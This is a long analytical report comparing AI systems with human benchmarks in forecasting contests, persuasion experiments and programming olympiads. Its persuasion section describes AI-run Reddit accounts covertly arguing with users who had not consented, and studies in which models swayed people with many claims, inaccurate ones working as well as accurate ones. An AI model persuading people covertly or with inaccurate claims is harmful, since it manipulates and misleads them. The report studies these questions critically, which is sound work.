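Good Judgment also asked whether the leading systems forecast at all or mostly repeat the market. The benchmark shows forecasters the market price from the day the question set was built. An earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. Good forecasts should usually be close to a good price, so a high correlation doesn't prove copying, but it does raise the question of how much a forecaster adds to the market price.

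Dominus tested this on 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. With a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. Without the correction, 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. Two of those, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), looked significantly better, which is about the number expected by chance if all 90 were exactly as good as the market.

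Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had named because it already topped the same leaderboard.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, which is slightly too harsh. The test uses ForecastBench's scores, which compare each forecast with the market price on the day of the deadline. The price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, about three-quarters, did no better than if they had copied the older price, though this count makes no allowance for chance.

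The superforecasters saw the market prices too, so the two sides were equal on this point. The results table in the 2024 paper lists the price as information given to some of the models and leaves the space for people blank, but Dominus found it attached to all 90 market questions in the human set. One superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The price was important. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 out of 100 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, so each added only five or six points to the market's forecast.

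### FutureEval: ten professionals and ten bots

In its July reply, Good Judgment praised FutureEval for keeping its human forecasts fresh and said that the professionals had led every season by a large margin. On 2 September, Metaculus published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which showed that the margin had already shrunk before that reply.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, picked for their past accuracy and clear reasoning, with a team of ten bots. In spring 2026, it ranked 173 bots on questions that the professionals did not answer and put the top ten on the bot team. It then compared the two teams on 99 other questions. Because the bots were chosen on separate questions, luck on the 99 could not affect which bots made the team. But the separate questions ran during the same season, so nobody could have known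 exactly which bots would be on the team when the season began.

Metaculus combined both teams' forecasts by the same rule, taking the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones. It then compared the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the true outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score −15.4 on that question. An average of −20 means the bots' probability for the true outcome was typically about 18% lower than the professionals', and an average of −1.25 means it was about 1% lower.

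| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its range follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. The change from spring to summer was well within chance, but the change from 2025 to 2026 was larger than chance would readily explain, since both 2026 ranges are far from −20. Either team could still be ahead by several points.

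A few questions can change these averages a lot because confident mistakes lower the score sharply. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the bots had given 5% to one outcome that occurred and the professionals had given it 50%, that question alone would have lowered the bots' average by 2.3 points, nearly twice the gap between the teams.

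The professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had an hour and a half at the end of those three days, so they could use more recent news than a professional had read on the first day. Metaculus hid each team's forecasts from the other, so neither team could copy.

The way forecasts were entered also affected scores. People enter numerical forecasts by clicking on a screen, while bots send theirs through software. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers used this to put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without better knowledge of the future. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

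The two teams' forecasts still received unequal post-processing. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result, and keep it within a minimum and a maximum. The bot team therefore pooled forecasts that were often already pooled and recalibrated, while the professionals' median received no recalibration. If that median was underconfident, as the superforecasters' was in the AIA comparison, recalibration could have improved it. The teams were so close that a small improvement would decide which one came out ahead.

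Builders have also put more effort into their bots. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news, run one standard prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of them came second out of 96 in spring 2025 but only 18th out of 173 a year later. Elaborate scaffolds had overtaken simple ones, so the bot team improved because of its builders' work as well as better models.

### Why the professionals did better one by one

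When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually on the spring questions, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. But as teams, the professionals and the bots performed almost equally well in both seasons.

The most likely explanation is that the bots had more to gain from pooling. Professionals read one another's forecasts and arguments before a question closed, so each answer already contained some of the group's knowledge, and taking the median of ten answers added less. Bots worked separately, so the median could cancel errors they did not share. The spring results fit this explanation, since the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. Metaculus did not test the explanation directly. A direct test would require professionals who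 could not see one another's forecasts.

The ranking method also hurt some bots because it added up points over all the questions, which put bots at a disadvantage if they failed to answer some. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and ranked 15th, despite a higher average per question than six of the professionals, though that average was very uncertain. But the 173 bots had many more chances than the ten professionals to reach the top by luck, which makes the professionals' dominance in spring more impressive.

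A buyer choosing between ten professionals and ten bots should compare the team scores. The individual ranking is better for judging whether any single bot matches a top professional.

### Adding more bots made the team worse

The bot team's result depends heavily on its size. In spring, performance was similar for teams of two to ten bots, declined for larger teams, and levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is worse than the bots' score in their first season, when the professionals won clearly.

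Lower-ranked bots are less accurate, and adding them does not cancel the errors that all the bots share. A median is robust to a few bad forecasts, but not to a majority of mediocre ones. FutureEval's near tie therefore applies to the ten best bots, chosen in a qualifying round. The comparison is fair because the professionals also had to qualify, but it is weak evidence about an average bot.

Douven found a more extreme case with 15 language models without access to search. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training ended, the mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Douven then used 160 earlier questions to set a weight for each model, and the weighted combination scored 0.241. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so raising one of their forecasts lowered the combined forecast.

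Learned weights are legitimate in a product, because anyone can calculate them from past questions. In a comparison with people, they raise the same issue as Platt scaling. A study that used learned weights to combine its models' forecasts, but took a plain median of its human forecasts, would credit the models with work the statistician did in weighting them.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and people also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, according to de Neufville, who works with the bot maker Preseen. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won before.

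Alexander cites the Cup as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human performance. De Neufville is more careful and compares such contests to exhibition matches. The result of an open contest partly reflects how many strong entrants each side has. If 30 bots and ten people of equal ability entered, a bot would have a three in four chance of winning. If people outnumbered bots, a person would be more likely to win.

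Doing well in several contests is better evidence of a bot's skill than winning once. The bots from Cassi and the company Mantic, which were fourth and fifth in the Cup on 20 August, had also qualified for FutureEval's ten-bot team in spring. In that season's individual ranking, all ten professionals finished above both bots.

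## Persuasion: AI and human persuaders on Reddit and in controlled experiments

Persuasion studies measure how far people's opinions move, so the human baseline depends heavily on who does the persuading and how hard they try. In the best-known comparison, which researchers at the University of Zurich ran on Reddit, AI comments changed people's minds at least three times as often as ordinary users' comments did. But the AI drafted 16 replies for each one it posted, while the users were unpaid and unaware of any contest. Later experiments paid people, gave them time to prepare or recruited champion debaters, and AI was usually still more persuasive. In the most demanding experiment, from 2026, AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared once it had to write at human length and speed.

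### How the Zurich accounts wrote their replies

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Someone whose view shifts awards the commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers replied to posts there from AI-run accounts and counted the deltas they received. They describe their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

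A model screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's last 100 posts and comments. Both used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" version used a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

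Each version drafted 16 replies to a post, and a language model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the text for harmful content, and the account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Commenter | Comments that won a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
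| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | | |

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped posts that later disappeared, which left 478, or about 160 for each version. The 95% range for the generic version is 12% to 23%, far above the human rate.

The human baseline consists of ordinary users' direct replies to posts. The forum's rules require these to challenge some part of the stated view, so the baseline excludes comments that merely agree. Any delta awarded later in the conversation a reply started also counts toward that reply, which favors the users.

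The researchers calculated the percentiles by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. These users are a much better comparison than the average comment, but an expert's record can reflect persistence as well as skill, since a user with an average success rate would earn 30 deltas from about 1,100 comments.

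### What the 16 drafts could explain

Best-of-n selection could in principle account for the whole gap. If each of 16 drafts independently had the ordinary 2.7% chance of winning a delta, at least one would win about 35% of the time, twice the AI's actual rate. Reaching 35% would require a judge that always picked a winning draft when there was one. The actual judge had to predict which reply would work, and drafts by the same few models tend to resemble one another, so their chances of success were probably not independent.

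Something other than selection also affected the results, because all three versions chose from 16 drafts, yet the fine-tuned one won deltas only about half as often as the others. The other two used drafts from three different models, which may have written better replies or given the judge more variety. Personal information made little difference. The personalised version led the generic one by 1.2 percentage points, which is well within chance.

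Users had no editor, no multiple drafts to choose from and no reward beyond the delta. But they could choose which posts to answer, while the AI had to answer the posts it was assigned. Replying quickly might have helped the AI, but the researchers report that adjusting for the time between post and comment did not change the result.

The researchers could have tested the effect of selection with little extra work. They could have had the same judge pick a winner from the human comments under each old post, then counted how often the winning comment had earned a delta. This would have given the human arm a version of best-of-n, although it would have measured a group of commenters rather than one person.

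The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that no such analysis followed, because the team dropped the study after a public backlash. NPR's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) reports that the university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, but the researchers had not asked permission from the people their accounts argued with. The forum's moderators called it an "unauthorized experiment" in a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

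### Measuring the gain from choosing the best message

A much larger experiment measured how much selecting among drafted replies adds to persuasion when everything else stays the same. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used more than 56,000 of these conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion. In some conditions, the AI drafted 12 or 20 replies at every turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

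For open models with only general chat training, selection added 2.32 points to an average opinion shift of 7.3 points, or 32%. For leading companies' models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added only 0.63 points to 9.8, or 6%. They suggest that these models give more consistent answers, so there is less to gain from choosing among them.

A simple formula shows why variety matters so much. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the judge's scores have a correlation r with true persuasiveness, then the expected gain from picking the top-scoring draft is

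gain = r × σ × m

where m depends only on the number of drafts. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore increases the gain by only 15%, while drafts that vary twice as much double it.

If selection had raised the success rate on Reddit by 6% to 32%, the generic version would have won deltas on about 13% to 16% of posts without it, still roughly five times the human rate. This comparison is rough, because a delta is all or nothing and a slightly better argument may persuade many undecided people at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also think their gain for open models is probably a lower bound, since the reward model chose among replies written with the same persuasion strategy. Even so, the low effort people put into ordinary comments probably explains more of the Zurich gap than choosing among 16 drafts does.

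Personal information again had a small effect. It added 0.43 points to a shift of 8.5.

### OpenAI's percentile of comments

OpenAI built a persuasion test from the same forum. Its models answered existing posts, and people rated the persuasiveness of the AI replies and the original human ones on a five-point scale. A model's percentile is the probability that raters find one of its replies more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-3.5 reached the 38th percentile, o1-mini the 77th and o1 the high 80s, according to a summary of Ars Technica's reporting, *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*.

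Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* quotes a passage in which OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini "within the top 80–90th percentile of humans". OpenAI saw no clear superhuman performance, for which it set a threshold of the 95th percentile.

The phrase "of humans" is misleading, because the test ranks comments, and the same person writes both good and bad ones. Selection alone can produce a high percentile. If an accurate judge picks the best of n human comments, that comment beats another random human comment with probability n/(n + 1). The best of four reaches the 80th percentile and the best of nine reaches the 90th. OpenAI's threshold is low for the word "superhuman", since it corresponds to the best of 19 ordinary comments.

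The test also measured a different outcome from the Zurich experiment. Its raters judged how persuasive a reply was, while the Zurich experiment recorded whether the original poster awarded a delta, which marks a change of mind.

### Paid persuaders in a live quiz

Controlled experiments can at least ensure that the human persuaders are trying. Results have varied widely across these experiments, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context.

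Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, rewarded both the persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. The paper is often cited as Schoenegger et al., after the lead author of earlier versions. Of the 1,242 people recruited in the United States, 180 took a ten-question quiz alone, 354 took it while chatting with a human persuader, and 354 took it while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two answers, and the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Everyone earned £5, and the 50 most successful of the 354 human persuaders earned another £10.

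When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, a lead of 7.6 points (95% range 4.7 to 10.6). Persuaders were told to argue for right and wrong answers equally often, so people working alone would have agreed with them about half the time by coincidence. Human persuaders therefore added about 10 points and Claude about 17.5. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% to 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% to 85.1%), where there was little room to improve.

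Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14, even though the prompt told Claude to be concise. A chat lasted at most three minutes, so typing speed limited how much people could write. Liu and colleagues estimated that the extra words could account for 6.5 points of Claude's lead, with an uncertainty range of zero to 12 points. Confident words such as "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for about 1.5 points, a smaller but more certain share.

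Writing more did not by itself guarantee a clear advantage in persuasion. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 wrote 51 words per question, more than three times as many as the human persuaders in the first study, but its overall lead of 3.2 points was not statistically significant.

Human persuaders did as well on the last question as on the first, so fatigue does not explain the result either. Claude started about 13 points ahead and lost about one point of its lead with each question, mainly when arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust it. Its overall lead might therefore have been smaller in a longer quiz and larger in a one-question quiz.

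### Debates with the same personal details

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave human and AI debaters equal access to personal information. They assigned 900 people to debate US political and social issues for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

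When GPT-4 had participants' personal details, the odds that they agreed more with its side afterwards were 81% higher than with an ordinary human opponent (95% range 26% to 161%). This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64% of the pairs where one did better (1.81/2.81 = 0.64). Without personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 22%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents with personal details did slightly worse than those without them, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

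Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that personal details had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, they corrected a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details was no longer significant (p = 0.07). GPT-4's lead over ordinary human opponents still holds, but the study can't show how much of that lead came from personalisation.

The differences in length and pay were almost the reverse of those in the quiz:

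| | Quiz, Liu and colleagues | Debate, Salvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Claude wrote five times as much | GPT-4 wrote less, as its prompt limited it to one or two sentences per stage |
| Time | At most three minutes per question | Three or four minutes per stage |
| Pay | Bonuses for the most persuasive people | No bonus for persuading |
| Experience | Online recruits without special training | Online recruits without special training |
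| Fatigue | Ten questions, with no decline among people | One ten-minute debate |

GPT-4's lead in the debates therefore can't come from writing more, although it could easily write within the time limit. Its human opponents may have lacked motivation, which could still explain the lead.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In the most thorough study so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to ensure that the human persuaders were skilled and motivated. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, mostly about UK policy. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Another group came from an online tournament in which 1,154 people had competed to change strangers' opinions. The best persuaders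 in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | What they received | Opinion shift, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About eight paid hours of research, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
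| Coached elite debaters | The same, plus about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders' effort and selection clearly matter. The best human group moved opinions twice as far as random members of the public did, which halved the AI's lead. A study that stopped at the first row, as many earlier ones did, would have exaggerated the AI's lead over experts.

The AI also had an advantage in preparation. It was instructed to supply facts and evidence, the most effective of eight strategies in the 2025 experiments with tens of thousands of people. The debaters held only about five practice conversations before their first test and got no feedback on whether they had changed anyone's mind. The coaching made up for some of this by letting debaters read the AI's instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.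 They improved by 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance.

The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words and delayed its replies by 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

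The canvassers' second task was to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues did not slow the AI down in this experiment, so nobody knows how much of the difference would remain if it had worked at human speed.

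### Speed, volume and skill

The lead of four to eight points is the relevant result for a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a team of people, because the campaign would also get the chatbot's fast, long replies. The slowed-down test, in which the AI only matched the coached debaters, is more relevant to whether AI argues better than people message for message.

Matching that group is still impressive. The slowed-down AI shifted opinions by about 9.7 points, compared with 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for random members of the public. These figures come from different experiments, but all the experiments used the same scale and the same kind of control conversation. The results suggest that, at equal length and speed, the AI is more persuasive than most people and about as persuasive as very well-prepared ones.

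The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters were closely but not exactly matched. The AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns, against 4.7 for the debaters, so it wrote roughly a quarter more words in total. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the debaters made four or five. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was, and that accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. Yet the debaters were just as persuasive with fewer than half as many claims, so something else in their messages must have made up the difference, though the study doesn't identify it.

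Message length also has diminishing returns. At full speed, the AI wrote more than five times as many words per message as when slowed down, but its persuasive effect was only about 40% larger.

The test conditions may overstate the speed advantage a campaign would get from AI. To keep AI-generated text out of the human arm, the platform disabled copying and pasting, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A professional canvasser who texts voters could paste in prepared paragraphs full of facts. Voters may also be less patient than the paid participants, whose opinion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few will read a series of 300-word messages from a stranger. The Zurich experiment, despite its faults, tested AI on people who had come to argue for their own reasons.

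The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant but small. A campaign that wanted a lasting effect might have to repeat the conversation, which is far cheaper with a chatbot than with a canvasser at £140 an hour.

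## Programming contests: how many submissions the AI was allowed

Programmers in a contest can find out whether a program works by submitting it, whereas the AI in the persuasion experiments had to guess which of its drafts would work. Judging software runs each submission on hidden tests and reports the result. With unlimited submissions, a contestant could keep sending programs until one passed, so contests cap or penalise submissions. An OpenAI system that competed at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) scored near the median with the 50 submissions per problem that people get, and above the gold threshold with 10,000. Newer AI systems have beaten the best people within the cap. But the cap does not cover programs that a system writes and never submits, and there can be thousands of those for a single problem.

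### How contests limit attempts

The IOI is for school students, who compete alone. Each of its six problems is worth 100 points, split among subtasks with easier or harder inputs. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask, and a program too slow for large inputs can still earn points on small ones. University teams at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) get credit for a problem only if their program passes every test. Heuristic contests on the Japanese site AtCoder set one open-ended problem and rank programs by the quality of their results. The rules in this table come from *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026).

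| Contest | Human side | Time | Cost of a failed submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | One person | Two five-hour sessions, three problems each | One of the 50 submissions for that problem |
| ICPC World Finals | Three people with one computer | Five hours, 12 problems | 20 minutes added to the team's time, if it later solves the problem |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | One person | Two days, one problem | A five-minute wait |

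AtCoder ranks contestants by running their last submissions on new inputs, so lucky scores on the provisional tests don't affect the final ranking.

At the IOI, time probably limits people more than the cap of 50 submissions per problem does. Contestants have an average of 100 minutes per problem, so using all 50 would mean submitting one every two minutes. A system running on many processors can write hundreds of programs in that time and then decide which to submit.

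### AlphaCode's ten submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) wrote about 100,000 programs per problem, grouped and ranked them, and submitted ten, according to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025). It placed around the middle of the field in contests on the website Codeforces. AlphaCode 2 wrote about a million programs per problem, still submitted ten, and did better than 85% of participants.

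Programs that are never submitted can still raise a score. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 programs, of which 10 are correct, and submits 50. If it picks the 50 at random, the chance of including a correct one is about 5%. If it first runs its own tests, and these remove 99% of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones, about 110 programs remain. Picking 50 at random from those raises the chance to 99.8%.

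### o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad

OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a system built on a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming, in the 2024 IOI. The system competed live and had the same ten hours as the contestants. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI says the system treated each subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 programs for it, although the results section gives that figure per problem.

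The system had to choose its submissions without seeing the official tests. The model wrote some programs to generate random test inputs and others to check whether an input satisfies the subtask's rules. The system accepted inputs that passed at least 75% of the checks, and collected 256 accepted inputs for each subtask. It then ran every candidate program on these inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs, because submitting two programs that behave alike would probably waste a submission.

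The system ranked the clusters using a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for failing tests, and moved a cluster down each time it submitted a program from that cluster. OpenAI had tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. The system took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it discarded programs for harder subtasks if their answers on the easy inputs differed from those of its solution.

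| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, choosing at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, using its selection method | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, submitting everything | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

o1-ioi's live score of 213 put it in the 49th percentile, well below the gold threshold of about 360. Its selection method scored 57 points more than random choice, and submitting every candidate program added another 149. The second gain came from oracle selection, because the official tests identified the programs that worked. It shows that o1-ioi generated enough good programs for gold, but not that it could have won gold. At the 2026 contest's limit of one submission a minute, submitting 10,000 programs for one problem would take almost a week.

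OpenAI later tried its next model, o3, on the same six problems, and o3 passed the gold threshold without the extra submissions that o1-ioi had needed.

OpenAI had o3 write 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computing, so o3 wrote about 20 programs for each one submitted. The model also did much of the checking within each attempt, often by writing a slow, simple program whose answers it could trust and comparing them with those of its faster solution. The test took place after the 2024 olympiad, but OpenAI reports that o3's training data ended before the contest and that a search of that data found none of the contest problems.

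On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without any selection. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised it to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214. About 70% of the gain therefore came from a check that human contestants can also run, though they have far fewer programs to check.

### What the unsubmitted programs are worth

Samadi and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA directly measured how writing more programs affects a model's score when the number of submissions stays the same. They ran gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, on the 2025 IOI problems and always kept to 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 332 when it wrote 50 programs per subtask and 447, above the gold threshold of 438, when it wrote 5,000. Problems had between 2 and 12 subtasks, so the larger run produced between 10,000 and 60,000 programs for each problem.

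The method of selection mattered even more. Choosing programs at random from the larger pool scored 300, and so did choosing from the biggest clusters. Agreement among programs was a poor guide on problems this hard, probably because many programs shared the same mistakes. Samadi and colleagues scored 447 by having the model compare pairs of programs from different clusters and ranking the clusters by their wins.

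Ficek and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, added feedback from the judge. Their system writes 200 programs, submits ten, and gets back a score for each subtask. The model then sees these scores and three of its earlier programs before it writes the next 200. Their larger model, Ultra-CC, had these average scores on the 2025 problems:

| What Ultra-CC was allowed | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| One program per problem | 304 |
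| One round: 10 submissions chosen from 200 programs | 344 |
| Five rounds: 50 submissions chosen from 1,000 programs | 502 |

After the first round, the AI gained 158 points by learning from its scores on each subtask and by writing 200 new programs after every ten submissions. The test doesn't show how much each contributed. Human contestants also learn from their subtask scores, but they can't write that many new programs.

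### The 2025 olympiad and the ICPC World Finals

OpenAI returned to the IOI in 2025 with a group of general-purpose models and kept to the same time limit and submission cap as the students. Its score would have placed sixth among 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power the entry used or how it chose its submissions. Each of these changed the score by more than 100 points in the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from the 49th percentile to sixth place came from better models.

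The organisers could check only part of what the companies did. IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025) record that one company competed on site under supervision and four competed remotely, where the IOI could not rule out human help. OpenAI, a new sponsor of the IOI, was one of the remote entrants. In a separate set of minutes, the IOI (2025) says that it verified remote entries "only by the honour system". It required those companies to state that they were unsupervised but had followed the human contestants' limits on time and submissions. The required wording does not mention computing or unsubmitted programs.

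At the ICPC World Finals that September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The system solved 11 problems on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth. The eight failures would have added 160 minutes to a team's time, but the ICPC uses time only to break ties between teams that solved the same number of problems. If each side had been allowed only one submission per problem, OpenAI's system would have solved 11 problems and the best human team would have solved at most 11.

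The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had competed under the same conditions as the students. It received the same problem file, had the same five hours and sent its programs to an official judge. But each team of three students shares one computer, so only one student can type or test at a time. With 12 problems, a team has an average of 25 minutes of computer time per problem.

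Google's entry had no such restriction. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes several agents that each propose a solution, run code and tests, and improve their work using all the agents' attempts. Google competed remotely, started ten minutes after the students, and solved ten problems. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

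Human teams might not have matched the AI systems even with more attempts. None of the 139 university teams solved Problem C, which Google's system solved within half an hour and OpenAI's system also solved. Those teams amount to 139 separate attempts by some of the strongest student programmers in the world.

### AtCoder's finals in 2025 and 2026

Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5% in AtCoder's ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* (2025). The model had led for most of the contest and finished second. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), Dębiak had hardly slept during several competitions over three days, a handicap that software does not have. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World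 Finals* notes that OpenAI, which sponsored the event, did not say which model it had used.

In a heuristic contest, programmers can measure their progress on inputs they generate themselves, so the number of ideas they can test matters more than the number of submissions they are allowed. A system with enough computers can test many ideas at once, though in 2025 this did not make up for Dębiak's better ideas. The Japanese company Sakana AI later won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people by combining several leading models. Its report, *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*, gives the computing cost as $1,300.

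By July 2026, OpenAI was winning easily, taking first place in both the heuristic division and the algorithm division, where problems have exact solutions. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that human contestants would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

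In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. It made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems and took about three hours to solve the first of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher describing the system as a model with a small amount of extra software that increases the computing it uses during the contest. The amount of computing it used is not public.

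A dozen people's worth of attempts would not explain the AI's lead. None of the 12 finalists solved problem C or E, so even if AtCoder had combined them into one entry and counted every problem that any of them solved, the total would have been at most three of the five. This oracle selection is generous to the human side and covers 84 hours of work by some of the best programmers in the world. It does not rule out an advantage from hundreds of parallel runs that share their progress.

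### Beating the top contestant at the 2026 olympiad

In February 2026, the IOI's committee had not yet agreed to hold an AI contest that year, according to the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026). NVIDIA ran Ultra-CC during the August olympiad without official status or supervision, and it scored 535.4. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the top contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026).

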